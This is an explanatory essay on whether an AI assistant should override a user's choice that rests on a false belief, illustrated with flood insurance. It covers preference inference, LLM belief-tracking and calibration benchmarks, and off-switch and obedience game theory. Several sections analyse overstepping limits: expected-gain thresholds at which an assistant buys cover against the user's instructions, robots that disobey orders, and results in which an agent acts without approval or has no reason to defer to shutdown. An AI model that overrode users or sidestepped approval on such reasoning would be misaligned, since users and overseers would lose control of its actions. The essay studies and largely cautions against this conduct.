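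Sometimes the set needs to be wider instead. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart are considering a joint investment. Abigail is certain that one state will occur, Bart is certain of another, and both rule out a third, in which the investment would pay off for both of them. At least one of them is badly wrong, so Gilboa and colleagues think it reasonable to doubt even what they agree on. They admit that this can go too far, because anyone could justify a bad bet by adding a far-fetched state in which everybody enjoys eternal bliss. For the flood cover, learning of a new dam upstream would give the user and the assistant a good reason to consider chances outside the range from 0.1% to 1%.

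## Telling a false belief from an unusual preference

Even if an assistant knows that a user is wrong about something, it may not know whether the mistake explains the user's choice. A user could underestimate the chance of a flood but turn down flood insurance for some other reason. Correcting the belief would then not change the choice, and overriding the choice would go against what the user wants.

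### One choice, two explanations

In an example from De Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Someone who sees only his choice can't tell which.

The problem affects all of *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning that uses people's behavior to infer a reward function, a numerical description of what they want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that more than one reward function typically fits the same behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in the models economists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices.

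In the flood example, two users could turn down the cover for different reasons. One thinks the chance of a flood is lower than 1%. The other accepts the 1% figure but hates dealing with insurers so much that they would need 540 to make up for it.

| | Optimistic user | User who dislikes insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a flood | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected payment from the cover | 60 | 600 |
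| Cost of dealing with an insurer | 0 | 540 |
| Most they would pay for the cover | 60 | 60 |

Both users decline at 300 and would buy if the price fell below 60. An assistant could therefore see how they respond to every possible price without learning which user has the false belief.

Offering a policy that pays only half the loss might help tell the two users apart. The optimistic user would pay up to 30 for it. If the other user dislikes all policies equally, they would refuse this one even as a gift, because it is worth 300 to them and the irritation is as bad for them as losing 540. But their dislike might grow with the size of the policy. If half the cover irritates them half as much, they would also pay up to 30. So the assistant can use this policy to tell the users apart only if it assumes, without having observed it, how the dislike varies with the size of the policy.

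### What a bet can reveal

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices never reveal what is good for people without some added assumption. They imagine a person who takes cake whenever the alternative is a painful early death, but who would be happiest if death were the only option. No choice could show this, because any choice would give her an alternative to death. They suggest using common sense and assuming that nobody is like this, but they point out that this is still an assumption.

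With reasonable assumptions, choices can also reveal mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin find a setting where what the person wants is obvious, use it to learn what they believe, and then apply that knowledge where their wants are less obvious. Like Bernheim's definition of a mistake, this method avoids circularity.

Their example starts with bets on a coin. A woman who has just seen three heads in a row can choose between these bets on the next flip:

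| | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Average for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet she takes | $85 | $120 | $102.50 |
| Bet she turns down | $120 | $90 | $105 |

If she wants as much money as possible and doesn't care how the coin lands, her choice makes sense only if she thinks the chance of tails is above about 54%. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she has seen no flips she takes the bet with the higher average payout. She seems to believe in the *gambler's fallacy*, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

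Now the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she is offered two bets. The first pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The second pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She prefers the first. An observer who assumed her beliefs were correct might conclude that she wants less fruit after a run of heads. Someone who knows about the fallacy can see that she expects tails and is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges. She therefore likes oranges more than apples, although the second bet would give her the same chance of winning more of them.

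Choices that seem to rest on a false belief can always be explained by an unusual preference instead. A gambler who bets on tails after three heads might simply enjoy making that bet, and this would fit everything she did. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer to explain her choices by the gambler's fallacy because it predicts what she will do in other situations, while the preference has to be made up afterwards to fit.

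An assistant could use the same method by looking for a choice that depends on the chance of a flood but doesn't involve insurance. Suppose a friend offers the user either 50 in cash or a ticket that pays 10,000 if the river floods this year. The ticket is worth 10 on average if that chance is 0.1% and 100 if it is 1%. The optimistic user would take the cash, and the user who dislikes insurers would take the ticket.

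This test assumes that money is worth the same to the user whether or not there is a flood. The same assumption is safer for a bet on a coin toss, since someone who has just lost 60,000 in a flood may need money more. But that need would make the ticket more attractive, so taking the cash would be even stronger evidence of a low estimate.

### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

The ticket isolates the belief, but an assistant will rarely find such a convenient choice in a user's history. It can instead use Bayes' rule to compare many combinations of beliefs and preferences that might explain what the user did. For each combination, it multiplies how likely that combination was beforehand by how likely the behavior would be if the user had those beliefs and preferences.

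Suppose there was a 10% chance that Ben came for anchovies and a 90% chance that he came for tuna, and that people who want tuna pick up anchovies by mistake one time in 20. The probability that he wanted anchovies and picked them up is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, and the probability that he wanted tuna and picked up anchovies by mistake is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Given that he picked up anchovies, there is about a 69% chance that he wanted them. But if the assistant knows that he hates anchovies, and so starts with a 1% chance instead of 10%, there is about an 83% chance that the same choice was a mistake.

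Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, made an early attempt to do this for sequences of actions. Their model allows for false beliefs and for temptation, which can make people abandon their own plans. It works as follows:

1. Describe a possible person, θ, by what they believe about the world, how much they value each outcome, how strongly they discount rewards that come later, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how randomly they act.
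2. Calculate the expected utility of each action using that person's own beliefs. A reward after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means more impatience.
3. Assume that the person usually takes the better action but sometimes doesn't. The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(α × EU(a)). If α is zero, they act at random, and as α grows they become more likely to choose the best action.
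4. When the person sees something new, such as a closed shop, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. Compare all the possible people by how well they explain the observed actions:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Evans and colleagues applied the model to someone walking through a small town to get a meal. In one case, the person takes a long route and eats at the Vegetarian Cafe. They may have chosen that route to avoid passing the Donut Store, where they knew they would give in. Or they may have wanted noodles, thought the Noodle Shop was open, and gone to the cafe when they found it closed.

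The model keeps both explanations and connects beliefs to preferences. If the person was confident the Noodle Shop was open, the route makes most sense if they liked noodles a lot. If they didn't think it was open, the route shows nothing about how much they liked noodles. The model can therefore support a conclusion about whether the person both wanted noodles and was misinformed, without certainty about either part separately.

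The flood example works in the same way. The optimistic user and the one who dislikes insurers would both certainly turn down the cover, so that choice doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose the user has also left the camera equipment in the cellar. Someone who thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1% might do that 90% of the time, and someone who thinks it is 1% only 20% of the time. If the two explanations were equally likely before, learning where the equipment is raises the probability that the user thinks the chance is 0.1% from 50% to about 82%.

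### How the explanations compared with people's

Evans and colleagues tested whether people explain behavior as their model does. In the first experiment, they told 120 subjects that the walker knew the town and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the Vegetarian Cafe. Subjects then rated four explanations for a new trip. They gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the walker had given in to temptation, when the trip ended at the Donut Store, or had avoided it by taking the long route.

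The second experiment did not specify what the walker knew or liked. The researchers asked 31 subjects to explain the trip to the Donut Store and 40 to explain the long route. Many mentioned false beliefs. One wrote that the walker had been going to the Noodle Shop "but when he got there, it was closed". For both trips, the top three explanations were the same for the model and the subjects, and both favored false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation.

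In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw a walker choose the Donut Store on two trips and the Vegetarian Cafe on one. Of these subjects, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, though counting choices would suggest a preference for donuts. The model's probability that the walker preferred the cafe was 59%. The margin of error on the subjects' figure was 7 points, so they may have been evenly split.

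These results show that people explain others' behavior with false beliefs and that a program can do something similar. They don't show that either is right, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority. The method also depends on including the true explanation among the candidates. An assistant that never considered that a user might dislike insurers would become very sure that the user was wrong about floods. Skalse and Abate think it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the real relationship between preferences and behavior, and that a wrong model can lead to faulty conclusions about what someone wants.

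Evidence about what a person has had the chance to learn can help here, because it doesn't come from their choice. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot vision system that tracks objects and who has seen them. The system assumes that people keep believing what they last saw until they learn otherwise. In one test scenario, which resembles Fred's boxes, a helper can hand Bob a nearby empty milk carton or a full one farther away. Similarly, an assistant that knows the user's figure came from neighbors who remember no floods has reason to suspect the estimate is too low. It still doesn't know whether the estimate is why the user declined.

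### Recording why someone wants something

De Font-Reaulx proposes a way to store the explanation once an AI has one. An ordinary utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values not having the flu, but not that she values the vaccination because of the flu. An AI that saw her get vaccinated might conclude that she likes vaccinations. His alternative keeps the two parts of an outcome's value separate, with r(o) for the value of an outcome o in itself:

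V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks vaccination will cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact of vaccination is then −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes the needle, so that vaccination is worth −1 in itself, its total value to her is 5 and she gets the vaccine. If she wrongly believes it does nothing, the total falls to −1 and she refuses. An AI can correct her mistake by changing only P, her own probabilities.

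De Font-Reaulx adds that P has to describe what o would cause. Insured houses probably flood more often than uninsured ones, because people in risky places are more likely to buy flood insurance. With plain conditional probabilities, the formula would count floods as an effect of insurance, so he uses the probabilities the person would expect if someone simply brought o about.

Before the price, the flood cover is worth 60 to both of the users who decline it. The formula shows how differently they reach that figure, and what a correction would do:

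| | Value in itself | Impact | Total | Total after correcting P to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic user | 0 | 60 | 60 | 600 |
| User who dislikes insurers | −540 | 600 | 60 | 60 |

After the correction, the optimistic user would buy the cover at 300 and the other user still wouldn't. An assistant that stored only the totals couldn't predict this difference.

Recording reasons also helps predict choices nobody has observed. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because he can guess that the stranger values their health. But the formula only proposes how to represent reasons and doesn't explain how to discover them. To fill in the table, an assistant would still need a way to find out that one user's value in itself is 0 and the other's is −540.

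### Where correction stops

The formula also assumes that r(o) contains no beliefs, and it is hard to find preferences for which this is true. The user wants to avoid losing 60,000. They may want to keep the money for their children, because they believe that their children will need it, because they believe that housing will stay expensive. An argument against correcting preferences at all starts from this:

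1. To find out what someone would want without their false beliefs, an assistant must separate their beliefs from their preferences.
2. Most preferences turn out to contain further beliefs.
3. If the assistant keeps taking beliefs away, it will end up with drives such as hunger and fear, which people share with animals.
4. What we value in a person includes their beliefs, hopes and memories, so what is left would no longer represent that person.
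5. The assistant therefore needs a line between the beliefs it replaces and the ones it keeps, and there may be no principled place to draw it.

The third step fails for most requests. Correcting beliefs means replacing only the false ones with true ones. The user's belief that housing is expensive may well be true, and if so, it stays. The assistant also needs to correct only the beliefs that the choice depends on, which in Ben's case means his belief about what is in the can.

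The argument is much stronger when a false belief supports a large part of someone's life. Suppose a user has spent 20 years building a perpetual-motion machine and asks the assistant to order a part for it. If they stopped believing the machine could work, they wouldn't want the part. But they might also lose their main ambition, many of their friendships and their self-image. There may be several equally reasonable accounts of what they would want instead, so although the assistant can correct the belief, it can't simply infer what the user would then choose.

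Some beliefs are also hard to separate from commitments. A user might turn down flood insurance because they believe that God protects the house. This belief implies that a flood is very unlikely, which is a factual claim, but the user may also regard buying insurance as a failure of trust in God, whatever the risk. Changing the probability to 1% would treat that commitment as a mistaken estimate. If an assistant can't tell whether the refusal rests on a factual belief or a commitment, it shouldn't claim to know what the user would choose with correct beliefs.

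### Can language models track what a user believes?

To apply any of this, an assistant must at least be able to distinguish what the user believes from what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested this in language models in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), and published a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release on the later version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the researchers gave 24 models 13,000 questions. The newer models, from GPT-4o in May 2024 onwards, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. They tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs. The models could therefore attribute a false belief to someone, but often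 failed to when that person was the user.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten models whose weights are public. They gave the models statements of the form "I believe that X" followed by the question "Do I believe that X?", to which the right answer is always yes, and varied the verb. With "believe", models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt", models were right 14 points more often when X was false.

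The models' written reasoning suggests that fact-checking caused many of their errors. In 43% of sampled answers, the model checked whether X was true and used the result to decide whether the user believed it. When X was false, these answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence telling the models that their job was not fact-checking. For "believe" and similar verbs, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%. Telling the models to check the facts instead lowered it to 37%.

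So the models mostly had the ability but were answering the wrong question. The test may partly explain this, since people rarely ask whether they believe what they have just said, and a model could take the question to mean "Am I right?" The models also differed widely. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 27B recognized 97% of the false beliefs and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B only 33%. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports a similar spread on its own false-belief tasks, where GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above the human participants and Claude Opus 4.1 about 18 points below them.

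Users seldom state a false belief this plainly. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify the belief behind a request and use it. In one of its 390 scenarios, a cook who assumes that sesame paste works like a stock cube asks for help dissolving it in boiling water. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch. GPT-5 identified that the paste shouldn't go in the pot and explained how to prepare it.

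Ruan and colleagues scored each model on the user's belief, the user's *profile* (which includes background and preferences), and the solution the model offered. The table shows the scores averaged over four subject areas.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution, when asked only to help | 24 | 33 | 42 |
| Solution, when told to infer the belief and profile first | 37 | 38 | 48 |
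| The same, with ten turns of earlier conversation | 68 | 69 | 62 |
| Belief, with ten turns | 69 | 68 | 66 |
| Profile, with ten turns | 42 | 47 | 44 |

Models' solutions improved on average when the models thought about the user's belief first, and more conversation improved them much more. Giving models a different user's belief and profile made their solutions worse. Ruan and colleagues separately examined real coding sessions and judged about 47% of users' instructions incomplete or incorrect. Agents noticed and adapted in only 19% of those cases.

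However, every scenario in the benchmark contains a mistaken belief, so a model that always assumed the user was mistaken would not score any lower. The scores therefore don't measure how often models mistake an unusual preference for an error. The low profile scores are a reason for concern, because telling the optimistic user from the one who dislikes insurers requires knowing what each of them wants, and the models were worse at inferring this kind of information than at inferring beliefs.

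### Learning from past choices

An assistant could avoid some of this guesswork by learning what a user wants from their earlier decisions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this with asking users to describe their preferences. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received their instructions. Both then predicted the person's choices from 13 new pairs.

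The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. With no information about the person, the AI was right 65% of the time. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions. People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words, because when Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, predictions based on them were right 73% of the time. When one copy did better than the other, 56% of people could tell which one worked better for them, which is not reliably different from guessing. Ellis and Huang got similar results with GPT-5.4.

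But the experiment measures success by what people chose later. If someone misunderstands a lottery in the same way both times, an AI that repeats the misunderstanding is scored as correct. An AI that predicts choices well will therefore reproduce the mistakes in them. If a user has declined flood cover for ten years because of the 0.1% figure, those refusals are evidence that they will decline again, but not that they would decline if they knew the risk.

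This is more worrying because Ellis and Huang found that the advantage of past choices over instructions was greatest for people who often chose inconsistently. For example, such a person may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but then prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair just divides both chances by four, so according to expected utility theory the preference shouldn't change. These choices may reflect something the person cares about, such as certainty, or errors about probability. An AI can predict the choices without knowing which, but an assistant needs to know which to apply the belief-corrected standard.

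### What asking can settle

In Ben's case, the obvious solution is to ask him whether he knows the can contains anchovies. Kőszegi and Rabin likewise suggest asking people who trade shares too often for their beliefs about the market. The answers could show whether they enjoy trading enough to accept losing money on it or wrongly think they can beat the market.

In the flood cover case, an assistant needs to ask the user how likely they think a flood is and whether they would buy the cover if the chance were 1%. It should ask for their estimate before giving its own, or they may repeat the assistant's figure.

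| User's estimate | Would buy at 1%? | Why they are declining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Yes | The low estimate |
| 0.1% | No | Something else would be enough, even with the right estimate |
| 1% | No | Something other than the risk |

The assistant can use these answers to distinguish between users whose purchases would look the same at every price. The second question also limits how far the assistant has to look into the user's beliefs, because it is only about whether this belief makes a difference.

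When asked, a user who has never thought about the chance of a flood may invent a number to be helpful. They may also be wrong about what they would do at 1%. Ellis and Huang's subjects had difficulty describing their preferences, which is a reason not to treat the answer as final. But answering a question about one choice is easier than writing instructions for many, and the assistant can ask about the ticket or the equipment in the cellar if the answers are inconsistent.

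If the user gives the chance as 0.1% but says they would decline at 1% too, because they would rather rely on their savings than deal with an insurer, their false belief doesn't explain the refusal. The correct figure is still worth mentioning, since it might persuade them to move the camera equipment upstairs.

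## How confident an assistant must be before it overrides

Suppose instead that the user puts the chance of a flood at 0.1% and says they would buy the cover if it were 1%. The assistant knows that the user is refusing because of the low estimate, but not whose estimate is right. The belief-neutral criterion does not rank the two options. An assistant that gives each estimate a probability can rank the options and work out how sure it would have to be before buying the cover against the user's instructions.

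### The threshold in the flood example

Let q now stand for the probability, in the assistant's view, that its own 1% is right, and assume that otherwise the user's 0.1% is right. Compared with declining, buying the cover gains the user 300 on average in the first case and loses them 240 in the second:

Expected gain from overriding = 300q − 240(1 − q) = 540q − 240

This is positive when q is above 4/9, or about 44%. At 4/9, the probability-weighted average of the two estimates equals the break-even chance of 0.5%.

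On this calculation, an assistant should sometimes override a user it thinks is probably right. The threshold for overriding is below one half because going without needed cover costs more than buying unneeded cover. If a flood would cost 200,000 and the premium stayed at 300, buying would gain 1,700 if the assistant were right and lose 100 if the user were, so the threshold would fall to about 6%. The assistant could then buy the cover while thinking the user was 94% likely to be right.

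Such a low threshold is a sign that something is missing. The calculation treats the user's decision as a second opinion about floods and gives no weight to its being the user's decision. Let k be the cost of overriding in itself, which includes the user's lost trust in the assistant as well as their lost control, the part that Harsanyi's procedural utility can represent. The expected gain becomes 540q − 240 − k, and overriding is worthwhile only if:

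q > (240 + k) / 540

| Cost of overriding, k | Confidence the assistant needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 81% |
| 250 | 91% |
| 300 | No confidence is enough |

A fixed k offers less protection when more is at stake. With a possible loss of 200,000, a k of 300 raises the threshold only from 6% to 22%. Anyone who thinks 22% is far too low must either let k grow with the stakes or hold that the user's control limits what the assistant may do, whatever the expected gain. The second option is a moral claim that this kind of calculation can't settle.

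### Comparing overriding with informing

So far the alternative to overriding has been to comply in silence, but the assistant can usually explain its estimate first. Suppose that an explanation takes 5 worth of the user's time. If the assistant is right, there is a 70% chance that it persuades the user. If the assistant is wrong, the chance is 20%, because the user knows the river well enough to see through most bad arguments. Then:

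Expected gain from informing = 0.7 × 300q − 0.2 × 240(1 − q) − 5 = 258q − 53

Informing is worthwhile once q is above about 21%. If q is 90%, informing gains 179 on average, while overriding gains 246 if k is zero and 146 if k is 100. Once k reaches 95, overriding is never better than informing, even if the assistant is certain. The threshold for k was 300 when silence was the only alternative to overriding.

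These persuasion rates are invented, and informing a user who never listens wastes 5. But when a user does listen, their reply is useful evidence even if they aren't persuaded. At these rates, the user still declines 80% of the time when the assistant is wrong and 30% of the time when it is right. If the assistant starts out 90% confident that it is right and the user listens but still declines, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 77%. With k at 200, the assistant was confident enough to override before the conversation but isn't afterwards.

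### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models the choice between obeying and overriding over many rounds. In each round, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or takes a different action. Both have the goal of getting the human what she cares about. She knows what that is, but the robot has to learn it from her orders.

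An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as its price or how long it takes:

R(a) = θ · φ(a)

Here φ(a) lists the features of action a, and θ lists how much the human cares about each feature. The human is *noisily rational*, meaning she usually orders the best action but sometimes orders a worse one, like the people in Evans and colleagues' model. A larger parameter β makes her err more often.

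Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the action that the estimate favors. They prove that an ideal version of the second robot never does worse on average:

1. The ideal robot has accurate starting probabilities for what the human might want and an accurate model of her errors, and it updates on every order.
2. It takes the action with the highest expected value.
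3. The action she ordered is always available.
4. So its expected value is at least as high as that of following the order.

A robot can do better than an obedient one only if it sometimes disobeys. The ideal robot always obeys a human who never errs. If she does err, it can gain by recognizing orders that don't fit her others. For example, a user who has picked the cheapest of several identical policies nine times may ask for a more expensive one the tenth time. As the robot learns more, it eventually obeys only the orders that are best.

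In the simulations, the human chose among 10 actions with 10 features each, with β set to 2 and the features and weights drawn at random. The robot used the weights that made her orders so far most probable. It earned more than an obedient robot and became less obedient as it learned. When the human was more erratic, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying but took longer to learn what she wanted.

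When the robot's model lacked features that the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had followed orders. An assistant whose model includes only money would make the same mistake with the user who dislikes insurers, treating the refusal as a slip and buying the cover. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

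Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect when its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would choose the same action using only the weights it infers from that order. With a complete model it nearly always would, so if the check often fails, the robot is probably missing something and should go on obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

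### Errors that don't average out

The human in this model errs at random, so her mistakes tend to cancel out over many rounds, whereas a false belief pushes every choice in the same direction. A user who wrongly thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1% will decline flood insurance every year.

Suppose an assistant assumes that the user knows the chance is 1%. It considers only two explanations for a refusal, that the user slipped or that the user dislikes insurance. It starts with a 10% probability of dislike, and expects users to decline 80% of the time if they dislike insurance and 20% of the time if they don't. After one refusal, the probability of dislike is 31%. After three it is 88%, and after ten it is above 99.9%. But this user doesn't dislike insurance, so each refusal makes the assistant more certain of something false. It may then turn down other insurance that the user would want.

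Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that a system that doesn't allow for false beliefs will interpret someone who fails because of one as wanting to fail. In their example, a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who has had severe allergic reactions to it. An intern who assumed that the doctor's beliefs were correct would have to conclude that the allergy had gone or that the doctor meant harm. A sensible intern would instead suspect that the doctor doesn't know about the allergy, and ask.

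Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people aren't noisily rational, and they cite Evans and colleagues' work on false beliefs as a step toward better models. Their proof still holds if the robot's model of the human includes her false beliefs. But it also assumes that the robot is right about the features of each action, including the chance of a flood. The proof therefore gives an assistant no reason to trust its own estimate of that chance over the user's.

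### Does uncertainty make an assistant defer?

Another line of research tries to make AI systems defer by making them uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for a human to approve or reject it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He doesn't know how much she would like it and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. If she rejects it, the result is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

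Asking is better because Alice will turn down the hotel if it would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, deferring is never worse than acting at once or doing nothing. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also prove that a robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer to her if she sometimes makes mistakes. Their example is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have access to an off switch.

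Neth gives two reasons why an uncertain assistant might still not defer. One is that Alice's answer may be misleading. Suppose Rob is more optimistic about the hotel and considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. Let ε be the chance that it is the opposite of what she really prefers. Asking is then worth:

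0.9(1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth's examples of misleading answers include misheard words, lies and self-deception. A false belief can also make an answer misleading, and it will often be much more likely than 1.2%.

This calculation assumes that Rob has to do what Alice says. He could instead listen to her answer and then decide, which under the usual assumptions is never worse than booking at once. But if ε is 2%, he will book no matter what she says, so listening doesn't give her any control. Neth's other reason is that some assistants might not want to listen. The proof that free information is never harmful requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to have the information.

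Designers hoped that uncertainty about human preferences would make AI systems defer without anyone having to specify those preferences correctly. If Neth is right, designers would instead have to set the system's starting probabilities correctly, which may be equally hard. The problem is worse in the flood example because the assistant is uncertain only about the river, not about what the user wants. Uncertainty about preferences therefore gives it no reason to defer.

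Differences in knowledge can provide a reason. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Value of running the code | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
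|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2, and the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average rises to 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goals, the best policy can include acting without permission.

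But Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. So an assistant that could give the user all its evidence about the river would lose nothing by deferring, provided the user drew the right conclusion. Passing on only part of the evidence doesn't guarantee this, and in some cases limited communication makes the ideal assistant defer less.

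### Two rules for deferring

According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), whether an agent should defer depends essentially on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's. Critch and Krueger describe one rule based on this comparison, under which an assistant defers when the human is more likely than the assistant to be correct, and another under which it defers when the human will believe that it should have deferred. The two rules differ when someone is wrong but wants the decision left to them.

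Under the first rule, the assistant in the flood example would override as soon as q is above 50%, which is the threshold for a k of only 30. The rule also doesn't depend on the stakes, so the assistant would use the same threshold for a choice of ringtone as for a choice of insurance. Although the rule is reasonable for deciding whose estimate to use in a calculation, it is a poor way to decide whose instructions to follow.

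The second rule fits a medical example from Critch and Krueger. A doctor is confident that an alert patient should have an anesthetic to help him sleep, but expects him to refuse. The law requires his consent for this drug, so she must ask him and accept his answer, however sure she is that it is wrong. She may not slip the drug in with his other medicines.

The user's later beliefs can depend on luck. After a flood, the user might wish the assistant had bought the cover. After a dry year, they would probably resent the wasted 300, even if the true chance had been 1% all along. Asking in advance is fairer. A user could tell the assistant to fix arithmetic mistakes without asking but never to buy anything they have declined, in effect setting k themselves.

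A user's wish for deference can itself be based on a false belief. Someone who says "leave it to me, I know this river" may be wrong about how well they know it, and might want less deference if they saw how their past guesses had turned out. But if a user says "leave it to me, it's my house", correcting their estimate of the flood risk doesn't affect their reason. The second rule protects both users as long as they want deference. Under the first, the assistant would override both whenever it thought it was more likely to be right.

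### How well calibrated are current models?

All these thresholds are correct only if q is accurate. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. An assistant that says 98% when it should say 82% will override too often, even if its designers have chosen the right k. With k at 250, it would expect to gain 39 by overriding but would actually lose 47 on average.

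Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a gap of this size in one recent model but not in another. He asked models from six companies 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents to read, GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 90% confident in every answer and averaged 98.5% confidence, but only 83% of its answers were right. When Claude Fable 5 was at least 90% confident, it averaged 94.5% confidence and was right 95% of the time. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5 became slightly overconfident, with 93.5% confidence and 89% accuracy. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the models' true accuracy was probably higher.

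Other tests have found similar differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and graded them by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105. Five models did worse than such guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, which scored 0.367.

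Models tend to be most overconfident when questions are hard. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were underconfident on easy questions. One of the tests resembles estimating a flood risk, because the right answer is a probability from official tables. Models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within a year, they put the chance at 34% on average, but it was about 10%. Across the whole test, models built to reason at length were nearly calibrated, while ordinary chat models were about 14 points too confident.

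An assistant also has to compare its estimate with someone else's, and models may favor their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models averaged 18 points higher for answers that appeared to be their own. Presenting a model's own answer as the user's improved the model's calibration. The models were fairly small, but designers could easily run the same test on a larger one before letting it weigh its 1% estimate against a user's 0.1%.

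Even an assistant that is calibrated overall may be overconfident when it disagrees with a user. Suppose it is right 90% of the time about whether a house needs flood cover, users are right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The assistant alone is right in 27% of cases, and the user alone is right in 7%. When they disagree, the assistant is right only 79% of the time. It would have to adjust its confidence for the disagreement before comparing it with the threshold for overriding.

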